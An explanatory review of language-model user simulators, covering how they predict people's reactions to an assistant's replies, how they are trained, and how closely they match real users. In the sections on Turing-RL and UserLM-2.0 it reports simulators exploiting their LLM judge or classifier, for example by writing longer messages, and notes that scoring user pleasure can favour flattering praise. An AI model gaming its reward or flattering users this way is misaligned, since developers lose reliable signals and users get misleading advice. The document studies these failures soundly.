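# Language-model user simulators: predicting how people will react to an AI's replies

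## What it means to predict a person's reaction with a simulated user

A user simulator is a language model that writes the human side of a conversation. A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to produce a likely continuation of the text it receives. A chat assistant is a language model that developers have trained further to answer requests. A user simulator instead receives the conversation up to and including the assistant's latest reply and writes what the user might say next. Researchers and companies use simulators to estimate how people would react to a reply without showing it to anyone.

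As a running example, suppose a user tells an assistant that she is about to leave her job to start a meal-kit delivery company, and pastes in her business plan. Most of the plan is careful, but it assumes that a new customer will keep ordering for two years, and without that assumption the company loses money on every customer. The assistant could praise the plan, tell her bluntly that it will fail, or ask where the two-year figure comes from and then point out how much depends on it. She might thank the assistant and quit her job, argue, stop replying, or produce a customer survey she hadn't mentioned. A simulator has to predict how the likelihood of each reaction depends on the assistant's reply.

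### The user as a distribution, and as a transition function

A prediction of this sort cannot sensibly be one sentence. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on LLM-based Conversational User Simulation*, define the task as modelling a probability distribution over a participant's next utterance, given the conversation so far and the participant's context, such as demographics, knowledge of the subject or personal circumstances. It helps to write the assistant's latest reply separately, since that is the part the assistant controls:

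U(u′ | h, a, c)

Here h is the conversation up to the user's latest message, a is the assistant's reply, c is the context, u′ is the user's next message, and the bar means "given". In the example, h contains the business plan, a is one of the three replies, and c might include the facts that the user is 34, works in logistics and has enough savings to last a year. In practice, one samples from the distribution by running the simulator, say, fifty times on the same h, a and c, and counts how many of the simulated users still intend to resign.

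Those fifty answers differ for two reasons. The same woman could respond to the same reply in several ways, depending on her mood or on what she noticed first. And the description in c, known as a persona, fits many people. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) points out that a short persona such as "a 30-year-old man" defines a distribution over users, not one particular user. A persona can be empty, in which case the simulator should behave like a random member of the population, or it can include a real individual's whole history of chats and documents.

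Simulators come in two main kinds. A role-playing simulator is an ordinary assistant model told to act as a user. A trained user model is one whose weights, the numbers that determine its output, developers have adjusted using text that real users wrote. They usually use supervised fine-tuning, which shows the model example inputs with the desired outputs and changes the weights to make those outputs more probable.

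The literature treats the simulated user as a "world" because the user plays the role of the environment in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program takes actions in an environment, and a transition function gives the probabilities of the next state from the current state and the action. In a conversation, the state is the text so far, and the action is a reply, which is added to the end of that text. The uncertain part of the next state is what the user writes, which is why Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, describe the user as the environment's transition function. A model that predicts what follows from an action is a world model, and Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, list user replies among the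 things that a text-based world model can predict, along with web pages and the output of computer commands.

Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable User Simulation*, write the probability of a whole conversation as a product of alternating factors, one for each thing the user says and one for each thing the assistant says. In principle, one can replace the assistant's factors with those of a different assistant and leave the user's factors unchanged. Every use of a simulator relies on this swap. It works only if the user's factors stay accurate when the new assistant behaves in ways that the assistant in the original data never did.

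### Planning, training and evaluation

Planning means looking at predicted reactions before choosing a reply. The assistant drafts several candidates, the simulator supplies likely answers to each, and a scoring rule V turns each answer into a number. The value of a reply is then the average score of the answers it would draw:

value(a) = average of V(u′), with u′ drawn from U(· | h, a, c)

The assistant sends the reply with the highest value. Errors can come from false predictions in U or from a bad choice of what V scores. If V measures only how pleased the user sounds, praise for the meal-kit plan may score highest even if the simulator is flawless. In *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026) trained a model that drafts a reply, predicts the user's response itself, and revises the draft if a classifier labels that response as dissatisfied. The user sees only the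 last version. This is meant to save the user from having to read a flawed answer, spot the problem and spend a turn explaining it. The paper also says that when the assistant lacks something only the user knows, it should ask her, because predicting her reply would be guesswork. The origin of the two-year figure is one example.

In training, the simulator supplies conversations for an assistant to learn from. Reinforcement learning scores outcomes with a number, called the reward, and makes the behaviour that led to higher rewards more frequent. For a narrow task, designers can write a rule for the reward. Peng, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Dyna-Q*, trained a system for booking cinema tickets with 80 points for a successful booking, minus 40 for a failure and minus 1 for every turn. There is no such rule for scoring advice on a business plan, so developers often use an LLM judge, a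 language model that scores text in place of a human rater. In the experiments of Suh and colleagues, the simulator receives a summary of what the user wants, and the assistant has to work it out from the conversation. After at most five user turns, two judges each give a score from 0 to 10, and the average is the reward. Training with people instead would be slow and expensive, and it would expose them to a half-trained model.

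The third use is evaluation, in which simulated users stand in for test subjects. The older method was to replay recorded conversations and compare the system's replies with the recorded ones. *User Simulation with Large Language Models for Evaluating Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Davidson, Romeo and colleagues, 2023) describes the problem with this method. The user's lines are fixed, so if the new system asks a reasonable question that the old one did not ask, the next recorded line fails to answer it, and the new system scores lower. A simulator can respond to what the system actually said. Developers can also use one to stage rare or risky situations, such as an increasingly angry customer, without involving a real customer. Davidson and colleagues wanted their simulator to complete tasks about as often as people do. They criticized earlier work for building simulators that completed as many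 tasks as possible, since such a simulator may learn an artificially efficient way of talking to machines. To measure the human success rate, they had eight people hold 1,165 conversations with two existing booking systems.

### Replies that nobody sent

Suppose the assistant praised the meal-kit plan and the user wrote back, "Great, I'm resigning on Monday." We can hide her reply from a simulator, have it predict the reply from the plan and the praise, and compare the prediction with what she wrote. This task is called next-turn prediction, and any large collection of real conversations contains millions of examples for training and testing simulators on it.

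The planner, by contrast, has to predict what she would have said to the blunt criticism, which she never received. Statisticians write Y(a) for the outcome that a person would show under action a. She has a Y(praise), a Y(criticism) and a Y(question), but we observe only one of them. Li and colleagues call the role of a text world model "explicitly counterfactual" because it has to predict how things would change if an action were taken, whether or not anyone takes it. Zeng and colleagues' assistant had to learn to predict reactions to all its drafts, including discarded ones that no user had ever reacted to. They filled this gap by querying a simulated user about each discarded draft. This is a workable fix, but the targets for those drafts are only as good as the simulator that produced them.

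More logs would not solve the problem, because the users who received blunt criticism differ from the one whose reaction we want to predict. Many of them probably asked for it or wrote in a way that invited it, and people who ask for harsh feedback tend to take it better. A randomized experiment avoids this problem by assigning replies at random, so that the groups are alike on average and the difference in their answers is the effect of the reply. Lin and colleagues argue that language models have the same problem when they simulate users, because they learned mostly from text that no experimenter randomized. The simulated user can become a different kind of person depending on the reply, with nothing to indicate the change, a fault they call user drift.

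An example from Tennenholtz and colleagues shows how a simulator can match its logs and still fail on a new assistant. A shop's assistant recommends one of two items. Customers buy the first item 80% of the time when it is recommended, and the second 20% of the time. In the logs, the assistant recommended each equally often, so half of all conversations ended in a purchase. A common way to train a simulator is to label each logged conversation by how it ended and teach the model to write a customer who fits the label. Suppose this simulator is used to test a better assistant that always recommends the first item. Real customers would buy 80% of the time, but the test would miss this improvement. The simulated customers would still buy 50% of the time, because the label determined the outcome before the assistant said anything.

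### Level fidelity and effect fidelity

Two standards of accuracy follow from this. Level fidelity is how closely simulated reactions to a given reply match real reactions in kind and frequency. Effect fidelity is how closely the change in simulated reactions matches the change in real reactions when the reply changes. The invented figures below give the share of users who say they will resign at once.

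| Reply | Real users | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | 60% | 70% | 52% |
| Question, then the main flaw | 30% | 40% | 38% |
| Difference | 30 points | 30 points | 14 points |

Simulator B is closer to real users on each reply, with an error of 8 points compared with 10 for Simulator A, but it misses more than half of the effect. An assistant told to risk annoying the user only for a drop of at least 20 points would choose correctly with A and wrongly with B. A constant error does little harm in planning because it cancels when the assistant compares replies. Estimating how many complaints a finished product will cause, however, requires accurate predictions for each reply, not just accurate differences between them.

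The distinction between levels and effects matters because levels are much easier to check. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, measured accuracy on both for the same simulated answers, using climate-messaging experiments in 62 countries, and found the two only weakly related. A common test for effects is whether the simulated effect falls within some margin of the human one, but *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026) shows that when the human effect is clearly small, a simulator that always predicts no difference also passes.

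### From spoken dialogue systems to language models

Simulated users are older than today's language models. They come from research on telephone systems that booked flights or gave out train times. Such a system needs a strategy for when to ask, when to confirm and when to give up, and in the late 1990s researchers began to learn these strategies by reinforcement learning. This required far more conversations than researchers had collected. *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques* (Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues, 2006) mentions one project with around 10⁸⁷ possible dialogue states, at a time when a typical collection held about a thousand annotated dialogues. A simulated user could produce as many conversations as the learner needed, and could respond to strategies that did not appear in the collected dialogues.

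The first statistical simulator, which Eckert, Levin and Pieraccini published in 1997, estimated the probability of each user action from the system's previous action alone. In the notation above, it kept a and dropped h and c. The actions were codes, such as "give the destination", with no wording. Schatzmann and colleagues illustrate the weakness with a simulated traveller who is flying from New York and, when asked for a destination, chooses New York. Researchers spent much of the next decade restoring the missing information. Scheffler and Young gave the user a goal that stayed fixed for the whole conversation, but this required mapping out every possible path by hand. Pietquin made each action depend on the goal and on a simple memory of what the user had already said. "Agenda-based" simulators, from 2007, kept the user's pending actions in a stack. According to *In-Context Learning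 User Simulators for Task-Oriented Dialog Systems* (2023), these simulators could behave realistically but needed hand-written rules that did not carry over to a new subject.

Researchers then began using neural networks to learn the user's behaviour from data. *Deep Dyna-Q* is the clearest forerunner of the present use, because Peng and colleagues called their model of the user a world model and built it into the booking system. From the state of the dialogue and the system's last action, a small network predicted the user's next action, the reward and whether the conversation would end. The system learned from both actual and imagined conversations. In the main experiments, a separate simulator played the part of the real users. After 300 rounds of training, the system booked successfully 65% of the time without imagined conversations and 78% of the time with ten steps of imagined practice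 for every actual one. When the researchers stopped updating the world model after its initial training, the success rate fell back to 64%.

Large language models made user simulators easier to build. Earlier simulators needed data or rules for each task, whereas Davidson and colleagues needed only a goal and two example dialogues in the prompt. The same model could play a hotel guest or a worried founder, in full sentences, with no further training. Most simulators since then have been assistant models instructed to play a user, and *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) cites a growing body of work showing that these simulators behave differently from real people. The paper's own models, which were trained on the users' side of conversations, behaved more like real users.

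## How simulated users are built

A role-playing simulator needs only an assistant model and a page of instructions. Trained user models differ from one another mainly in how simulated messages are scored against real ones during training.

### Role-play prompting

A role-playing prompt usually contains a description of the user, her goal, rules about how people write, and a signal for ending the conversation. The prompt in *HUMANLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) is typical. It supplies a persona and tells the model to act as a real person called HUMAN, with stable values, changeable emotions and some concern for time and money. *Flipping the Dialogue* describes prompts with more advice on style, which tell the model to spread the request over several short messages and make occasional typos. For the meal-kit founder, the prompt might add that she has a customer survey and will mention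 it only if asked.

Role-play needs no new human data because the model has already learned from human writing. But developers have since trained the model to be helpful, complete and clear, and a prompt does not undo that training.

*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a travel-planning task in which the user has a private list of ten preferences and the assistant opens by asking how she is. The human participant answered, "Great, I'm alright! Thanks." An assistant model playing the same user replied that it was in town for the day, wanted recommendations, and would prefer COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. Across model families, assistant models playing users mentioned between 2.8 and 6.6 preferences per message, compared with 0.9 for people.

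*Flipping the Dialogue* found a more basic failure in a test where the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant said it didn't know and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, offered an answer 61% of the time, which a person who needed the answer could not do. A stronger assistant is not necessarily a better simulator. GPT-4o beat its smaller version, GPT-4o-mini, on only two of the paper's six tests. Much newer models still simulate users poorly. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) tested six prompted assistants, and conversations from the best of them, GPT-5.6-Sol, passed as human only 10.2% of the time.

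### Training on the user's side of real chats

Developers normally train a chat assistant to write the assistant's half of a conversation. UserLM, the model introduced in *Flipping the Dialogue*, learns the other half by next-turn prediction on WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT. After the assistant's last reply, it has to produce a marker that ends the conversation. In the notation used earlier, training lowers this quantity:

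loss = −(1/N) · Σ log U(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁, h, a, c)

Here w₁ to w_N are the tokens (words or pieces of words) of the real message. The loss is small when the simulator gives each of them a high probability. The context c is a short summary of what the user wanted, which GPT-4o wrote after reading the whole conversation. The researchers limited the summary to the user's general goal because the simulator merely repeated a complete summary. Without any summary, they could not steer the simulator towards a task.

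The usual measure of fit is perplexity, the exponential of the loss. It is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. UserLM-8b, trained on about 344,000 conversations, reached a perplexity of 4.3 on messages from people who were not in its training data. An assistant model of similar size reached 21.4 on the same messages. On PRISM, a separate collection of conversations with participants from 75 countries, UserLM-8b reached 7.4 and the assistant model 36.3.

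UserLM-8b's opening messages were about as varied as real ones. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, estimated an average 80% chance that a person had written them, compared with 90% for real messages and 3% for GPT-4o's. When asked to answer its own question, UserLM-8b stayed in the user's role 94% of the time. On a 0-to-100 score for ending conversations at the right point, which penalizes both missed and premature endings, it got 64 and GPT-4o got 1.

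The researchers then had simulated users bring 65 mathematics and programming tasks to a GPT-4o assistant. The assistant scored 74.6 when GPT-4o also played the user and 57.4 when UserLM-8b did. The researchers consider the lower score more realistic. They may be right, but the experiment can't show this because no people attempted the same tasks. UserLM-8b often added requirements of its own, such as a particular name for a function. Gul and colleagues note that a simulator that leaves out part of the task can make a good assistant look bad. In one of their examples, UserLM-8b ends the conversation before it has told the assistant everything it needs.

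UserLM also represents users in general and doesn't distinguish one person from another. Because it is trained to match users' wording, it can learn how people talk without learning what they are likely to think. Wu and colleagues saw this in their fine-tuned models, which copied a person's tone well but often took the opposite side from that person.

### Predicting the state behind the reply

HumanLM, the simulator built by Wu and colleagues, is an attempt to fix this. Before writing a reply, it reasons about six aspects of the user's state. For the founder, who has just been asked where her two-year figure comes from, these might be:

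- belief: people mostly do what they say they will do
- goal: to find out whether her survey is good enough
- value: decisions should rest on evidence
- stance: partly disagrees that the figure is a weak point
- emotion: mild worry about the figure
- communication: brief, answers and then asks a question back

Training uses reinforcement learning. In some rounds the model writes only one aspect of the state, in others a full reply, and an LLM judge compares the output with what the real person wrote. The judge picks out one to three key points in the real response and rates from 0 to 1 how well the output matches each. The average of these ratings is the coverage C. A penalty P, also from 0 to 1, covers unsupported or contradictory additions:

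score = max(0, min(1, C − P))

The standard training method in the work described below is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model produces several outputs for the same input, and training makes the better-scoring ones more probable.

Wu and colleagues argue that skipping the states and scoring only the replies gives the model too little information. Suppose the real reply was sympathetic, critical of a policy and sarcastic. Three simulated replies that each get a different one of these right would earn about the same score, so the model could not learn from the score which part to keep. Scoring stance separately from emotion provides that information.

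The HumanLM paper introduces HUMANUAL, a benchmark of 216,000 responses from 26,000 people, to test its approach. The benchmark covers news comments, book reviews, opinions on personal dilemmas, political blogs, emails and chats with assistants. HumanLM beat the best alternative on all six datasets, by a relative average of 16.3%, but the scores were very low. HumanLM averaged 13.2 out of 100, and plain fine-tuning 6.5. On chats with assistants, which matter most for predicting how people react to an AI's replies, HumanLM scored 6.1, only 0.25 points above the best alternative. The judge is strict, and nobody could be expected to guess a stranger's next message exactly, but scores this low mean that the simulator usually missed what the person said.

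The researchers also ran a study with 111 people. Each participant answered questions about their values and way of communicating, wrote a reply to a Reddit post about a personal conflict, and then compared that reply with three simulated versions. Participants rated HumanLM's version the most similar 41.4% of the time, compared with 30.6% for the untrained model with reasoning and 27.9% for a model trained only on the overall reply score. The design is good because people are the best judges of whether a reply resembles their own, but the study tested reactions to a stranger's post rather than to an assistant.

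HumanLM is limited in what it can learn about hidden states because the judge checks them only against the written response. If the founder was frightened but wrote a breezy message, the training signal favours the state "relaxed".

### Rewarding replies that pass for the user's own

The same person could answer the same message in many ways, and both UserLM and HumanLM learn from the one answer she happened to give. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, instead reward a reply for being hard to tell apart from hers. Their method, Turing-RL, shows an LLM judge the user's history, her real reply and a simulated one, in random order. The judge gives a score s from 1 (the real reply is clearly the human one) to 7 (the simulated reply is), and the reward is:

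r = (min(s, 5) − 1) / 6

A tie (s = 4) earns 0.50, and scores of 5, 6 and 7 all earn 0.67. The reward is capped because a simulator can exploit the judge. If the judge rates the simulated reply as certainly human, the simulator has probably found a style that the judge associates with people, making its replies seem more human than real ones. Wang and colleagues saw this happen in early runs without the cap. The cap reduces the incentive to exploit the judge but does not remove it, since a 5 still earns more than a tie.

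The Turing-RL study compared its method with a similarity reward adapted from HumanLM and with a reward for reasoning that makes the user's actual words more probable. All three methods started from the same fine-tuned model and used the same user histories. Another LLM judged Turing-RL's replies the most human-like on both chat and Reddit data. Those replies also matched the content of the real ones about as closely as replies from the model trained for similarity did.

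The simulated replies did less well with human judges. The researchers recruited 360 people, showed them a user's history and two replies, and asked which one the user had written. The table shows how often they picked the simulated reply, as a share of the 600 choices in each cell.

| Training | Chat | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 49% | 41% |
| Similarity reward | 50% | 52% |
| Turing reward | 57% | 50% |

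If people could not tell the replies apart, they would pick the simulated one half the time. On chat, fine-tuning alone had already reached that rate. Turing-RL's 57%, with a margin of error of 5 points, is significantly above 50%, so people could tell the replies apart to some extent but tended to choose the wrong one. Kang and colleagues object to pairwise Turing tests in general because a simulator can win them by always giving the most typical human reply, whereas real people are sometimes odd. A population simulated this way would lack variety, even though each reply looked convincing.

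Gul and colleagues pursue the same goal with a trained classifier in place of the LLM judge, and they add a check on whether the simulator sticks to its task. Their model, UserLM-2.0, starts with fine-tuning on WildChat and then learns from this reward:

r = quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination)

Quality is 0 if the simulator copies its instructions, repeats itself or acts as the assistant, and 1 otherwise. Coverage is the share of the user's requirements that the simulator has communicated. Naturalness is 1 if the classifier rates the user's messages as more likely real than simulated, and 0 if not. Termination adds 0.2 for stopping once all the requirements are met and subtracts 0.2 for stopping too early.

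When the researchers kept the classifier fixed, the simulator learned to fool it within 75 training steps by writing much longer messages and taking fewer turns. They therefore retrained the classifier every 25 steps on the simulator's latest conversations, so that it soon learned to detect each new trick. UserLM-2.0 produced valid conversations for 46.2% of tasks, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator. A valid conversation had to communicate at least 80% of the requirements, end properly and look natural. The test for looking natural was lenient, because a conversation only had to fool one of three detectors.

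A simulator that writes convincingly as a particular person can also be used to impersonate them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the risk and recommend watermarks and better detectors.

### Reported thoughts and difficult behaviour

Written replies may reveal only part of what users think, so researchers can also ask users directly. For *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,058 people to do everyday tasks of their own choosing with one of 20 language models. As they chatted, participants privately noted why they sent each message and what they thought of each answer. The dataset has 2,155 conversations and 10,174 notes.

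In one conversation, a user asks for help preparing for a trip. In notes explaining her reactions, she writes that she is nervous because she has rarely travelled abroad. The assistant sends a standard checklist, which she finds generic because it ignores the conference she is going to, but her next message just asks for a more structured breakdown. A simulator trained on the messages alone would learn only that she wanted better formatting. Jin and colleagues found that leading models were poor at inferring the notes from the conversation, and that supplying the notes improved predictions of the user's behaviour by a relative 41.7%. The setting was somewhat artificial, because having to explain their reactions may have changed how participants reacted, and they had only ten minutes for each task.

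*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator built at Meta using these notes. In the first of three training stages, the model learned to predict the next human message from 21.2 million examples. It then learned from the ThoughtTrace conversations to write a private thought before each message. The assistant talking to the simulator receives only the message, not the thought. The training targets for these thoughts were the participants' own notes, whereas HumanLM had to infer such states from the reply.

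The last stage was reinforcement learning on 24 tasks, one of which taught the simulator to be difficult in realistic ways. The researchers had GPT-5.6 search the ThoughtTrace conversations for uncooperative behaviour and sort what it found into 13 types. The most common, at about 40% of cases, was judging an answer by a standard that the user never mentioned. Others include adding requirements once the assistant has made progress, not answering its questions, blaming it for failing to guess something, relying on a false premise, and dropping a topic halfway. In simulated customer-support conversations, the model had to act out an assigned type, and a judge scored the result:

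r = (2.0e + 1.5p + 1.0n + 0.5c) / 5

Here e measures whether the behaviour appeared, p whether it came at a suitable moment, n how natural it was, and c (not the context c used earlier) whether the user stuck to the facts of the scenario. The reward is halved if the simulated user describes the behaviour instead of showing it, for instance by saying that she is being impatient.

This should help against simulators that are too cooperative, but it doesn't teach the model how often people are difficult. The designers chose to assign a behaviour in two thirds of the conversations in this task. The formula also gives 70% of its weight to showing the behaviour at the right time and only 10% to consistency with the facts. To find out how many users would ignore a clarifying question, a developer would need to check the simulated rate against real conversations.

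The 9-billion-parameter version of MIMESIS scored 65.7 on SOUL-Index, a broad test of human simulation, just ahead of Claude Opus 5 at 64.9. Its lead was much larger on the conversational part, with 75.1 against 61.7 for the best competitor. But MIMESIS had trained on the 23 SOUL tasks, and GPT-5.5 served as a judge in both training and testing, so the comparison favours it. RealUserSim, which compares simulated conversations with real ones, provides stronger evidence. MIMESIS scored 94.0 on RealUserSim, against 80.6 for Claude Opus 5, with the largest gains in how users release information and pace the conversation. On customer-service tasks, it was roughly level with the best earlier simulator.

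Scores from different papers are not comparable, even on the same data. Phan and colleagues measured a score of 29.8 for a released HumanLM model on the HUMANUAL chat data, while Wu and colleagues had reported 6.1 for their HumanLM model.

### Base models and better descriptions

Kang and colleagues think that much of this training repairs damage that developers could have avoided. A base model is a language model without the further training that makes it an assistant. People of all kinds wrote the text it learned from, so it has to work out from the context what sort of person is writing. Kang and colleagues call it a persona mixture model and describe the distribution it learns as:

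p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) · p(z | c) dz

In this formula, c is the conversation so far, u is the next message, and z is the writer's state, including personality, mood and beliefs. The model in effect estimates who might be writing, p(z | c), and then what such a person would say, p(u | c, z). Many writers are possible when there is little context, but a few messages from a particular person narrow the range. Training the model as an assistant replaces this range of possible writers with a single voice.

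The researchers compared seven base models with the assistants made from them. They scored both on Reddit posts and two collections of AI chats using MAUVE, which measures how closely two sets of texts overlap. A score of 1 is a perfect match. The base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97, and the assistants scored considerably lower. In the travel-planning example, the base model answered the greeting with "I am doing great. Thanks."

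*Flipping the Dialogue* reports a contrary result on one measure, perplexity. On WildChat messages, an 8-billion-parameter base model with no further training scored 48, worse than the corresponding assistant's 21. This is probably because the test included opening messages, for which the model has no conversation to continue, whereas Kang and colleagues always provided at least one message from each side. The two papers still agree that a base model is the better starting point. UserLM fitted real messages better when it was trained from a base model than from an assistant.

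Base models also drift off topic and lose track of the user's aims in long conversations. Kang and colleagues address this with a tandem model, in which the base model writes several candidate messages and an assistant model picks one. The assistant model is not allowed to edit the message, because that would reintroduce its own style. The tandem kept nearly all of the base models' variety. In restaurant and hotel bookings, it also came closest to the order in which people inform, ask and confirm. But the assistant model can only choose among the messages the base model writes, and neither model is good at imitating a lack of knowledge, so a simulated novice tends to make fewer mistakes than a real one.

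Another approach is to improve the description the simulator receives, without changing the simulator itself. In *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) write this description in two parts, one for the user's task and one for her habits, such as how she phrases requests and gives feedback. They test a description by checking how well a simulator can use it to recreate the original conversation. A judge compares the two conversations and explains what the description missed, and a language model then revises the description. One round of this raised the average fidelity score from 3.4 to 4.9 out of 10, and ten rounds raised it to 6.1.

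Running these simulations for every user takes a lot of compute, so the researchers trained a small model, UserRepGen-4B, to write the improved description directly. Simulators that used its descriptions were more faithful than those that used GPT-5.5's. But the method needs a past conversation with the person, and the fidelity scores come from a task in which the model writing the description has already seen the conversation that the simulator must recreate. The descriptions also helped on tasks they had not been based on, which is more relevant to prediction.

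### One message under three objectives

Training rewards UserLM for matching the user's words, HumanLM for matching the user's underlying state, and Turing-RL for writing a reply that could pass for the user's own. Suppose the assistant has asked the founder where her two-year figure comes from, and her actual reply was "asked 40 people at my gym and most said they'd keep ordering. is that not enough?" The table shows scores for three simulated versions of that reply. The scores are invented, but they follow the formulas above.

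| Simulated message | Shared wording | State score | Turing reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "asked 40 people at my gym and most said they'd stop ordering. is that not enough?" | All but one word | 0.1 | 0.33 |
| "The figure comes from a survey of 40 gym members, most of whom indicated they would continue ordering. Would you consider that sufficient?" | Little | 0.9 | 0 |
| "hmm ok. what's normal for meal kits then?" | None | 0 | 0.50 |

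UserLM's training measures how probable the simulator made the real message, and never scores a simulated one. A simulator inclined to write the "stop ordering" version would have the facts backwards, but its loss would still be small because it would have given a high probability to every word of the real message except "keep". The formal version contains everything the founder said, but no one would believe she wrote it. She might easily have asked the question about meal kits, but it earns no state score because she happened to ask something else.

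Which error matters depends on how the simulator is used. An assistant choosing between replies needs to know that the founder will defend her figure with a survey, and the formal version predicts this. But that version would be of little use to a developer testing whether an assistant can cope with terse, incomplete messages. All three objectives train the simulator only on reactions to messages that users actually received, so none of them directly trains it for effect fidelity.

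The objectives also affect the spread of reactions differently. Suppose that 60% of users in the founder's position would defend the figure and 40% would ask for help. The loss used to train UserLM is lowest when the simulator produces these reactions in the same proportions. If the simulator is instead rewarded with 1 for matching the real user's reaction and 0 for missing it, reproducing those proportions averages 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, while always defending the figure averages 0.60. Training on similarity therefore pushes the simulator towards giving the most common reaction every time, although it may stop well short of that. An assistant that ran such a simulator fifty times would see no requests for help and wrongly conclude that nobody needed it.

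The retrained classifier in UserLM-2.0 has the opposite effect. It is trained on equal numbers of real and simulated conversations. If 60% of real users defended the figure and simulated users always did, the chance that a defensive message was real would be 0.6 / (0.6 + 1.0), or 37.5%. That is below the 50% threshold, so the message would score nothing for naturalness. The simulator would do better if it sometimes asked for help.

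## How closely simulated users match real ones

Researchers can measure level fidelity directly by giving people and simulators the same task with the same assistant and comparing the results. Two groups published such comparisons in 2026. Both used τ-bench ("tau-bench"), a test of customer-service agents that Yao and colleagues introduced in 2024. An agent is an assistant that can also take actions, which in τ-bench means looking up and changing records in the database of an online shop or an airline.

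In each of the 165 tasks, a simulated customer receives an instruction that the agent cannot see. One customer wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches, and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no clicky keyboard that is also full-size and backlit, he wants to exchange only the thermostat. The agent has to find this out by talking to him, and it must follow the shop's policies. A program then checks whether the database ended in exactly the right state. The pass rate is meant to measure the agent, but it also depends on how well the simulated customer explains the request.

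Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulated customer with 451 US residents recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They read the instruction, played the customer in a chat with a GPT-5.2 agent, and then answered a survey about it. Three separate groups each covered all 165 tasks, for a total of 495 conversations. The researchers then ran the same tasks and agent with 31 simulators. Twenty-seven were general-purpose models told to play the customer, and the other four, including UserLM-8B and a version of HumanLM trained on opinions, were specially trained to imitate people.

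### From conversations to a score

The comparison covers four kinds of behaviour:

- communication style: how long and how varied the messages are, and how often they are polite or only a few words long
- information pattern: how much the customer reveals at once, such as the number of order numbers and email addresses per message
- clarification: how often the customer hedges, sounds certain, asks questions or pushes back
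- error reaction: how often the customer shows frustration, makes accusations or changes plan

A program counts these features using word lists and text patterns. If a feature has the average value M for a simulator and H for people, its score is:

agreement = 100 × 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H)

A feature scores 100 when its value is the same for simulated and real users. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a score of about 48. Messages of three words or fewer made up 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages and 29.0% of people's, which gives a score of about 7. The score for each of the four kinds of behaviour, D1 to D4, is the average of its features' scores.

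A fifth component compares outcomes. The researchers sorted the tasks into five bands of difficulty, based on the agent's average pass rate across all simulators. They then computed the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |p_sim(b) − p_human(b)|

Here n_b is the number of tasks in band b, N is the total number of tasks, and the two p's are the agent's pass rates with the simulator and with people. An ECE of 0.10 means the simulated pass rate within a band is off by 10 percentage points on average.

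The last component, E, concerns opinions. The model playing the customer also rates conversations that people rated in the survey, and E is 100 minus its average error as a percentage of the scale. The User-Sim Index is the average of all six:

USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 · (1 − ECE) + E) / 6

Even two groups of people would not score 100 against each other, so Zhou and colleagues compared their three human groups with one another to find a realistic ceiling, which was 92.7.

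| Customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Error reaction | ECE | Survey | USI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 0.081 | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 0.119 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 0.172 | 72.1 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 0.096 | 73.7 | 71.2 |
| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 0.140 | 67.4 | 62.0 |
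| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 0.081 | 72.7 | 60.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 32.6 | 71.9 | 46.6 | 44.9 | 0.139 | 73.4 | 59.2 |
| HumanLM | 30.1 | 19.5 | 38.5 | 50.7 | 0.192 | 61.6 | 46.9 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best of the 31 simulators. The gap between simulators and people was widest on style, where no model scored above 60.8. In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier, and the agent asks for his name, postcode and order number. The human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o gave the same details in full sentences and added that it unfortunately didn't remember the order number. GPT-4o finished the task in three turns, compared with eight for the participant.

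Simulated and real users also reacted differently to mistakes. When an airline agent pulled up the wrong booking, the human participant wrote "Wrong reservation" and then repeated it. GPT-4o, simulating the user, apologized and asked for help finding the right booking, but also told the agent to add three bags to the wrong one.

Special training did not help on this test. The best of the four specialized models, CoSER-8B, scored 67.2. UserLM-8B outscored five general-purpose models but scored lower than most of them, and HumanLM came last. UserLM-8B sounded certain in 10.6% of its messages, compared with 1.0% for people, and sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. It was trained to continue open-ended chats, whereas a τ-bench customer has to follow a detailed instruction for many turns.

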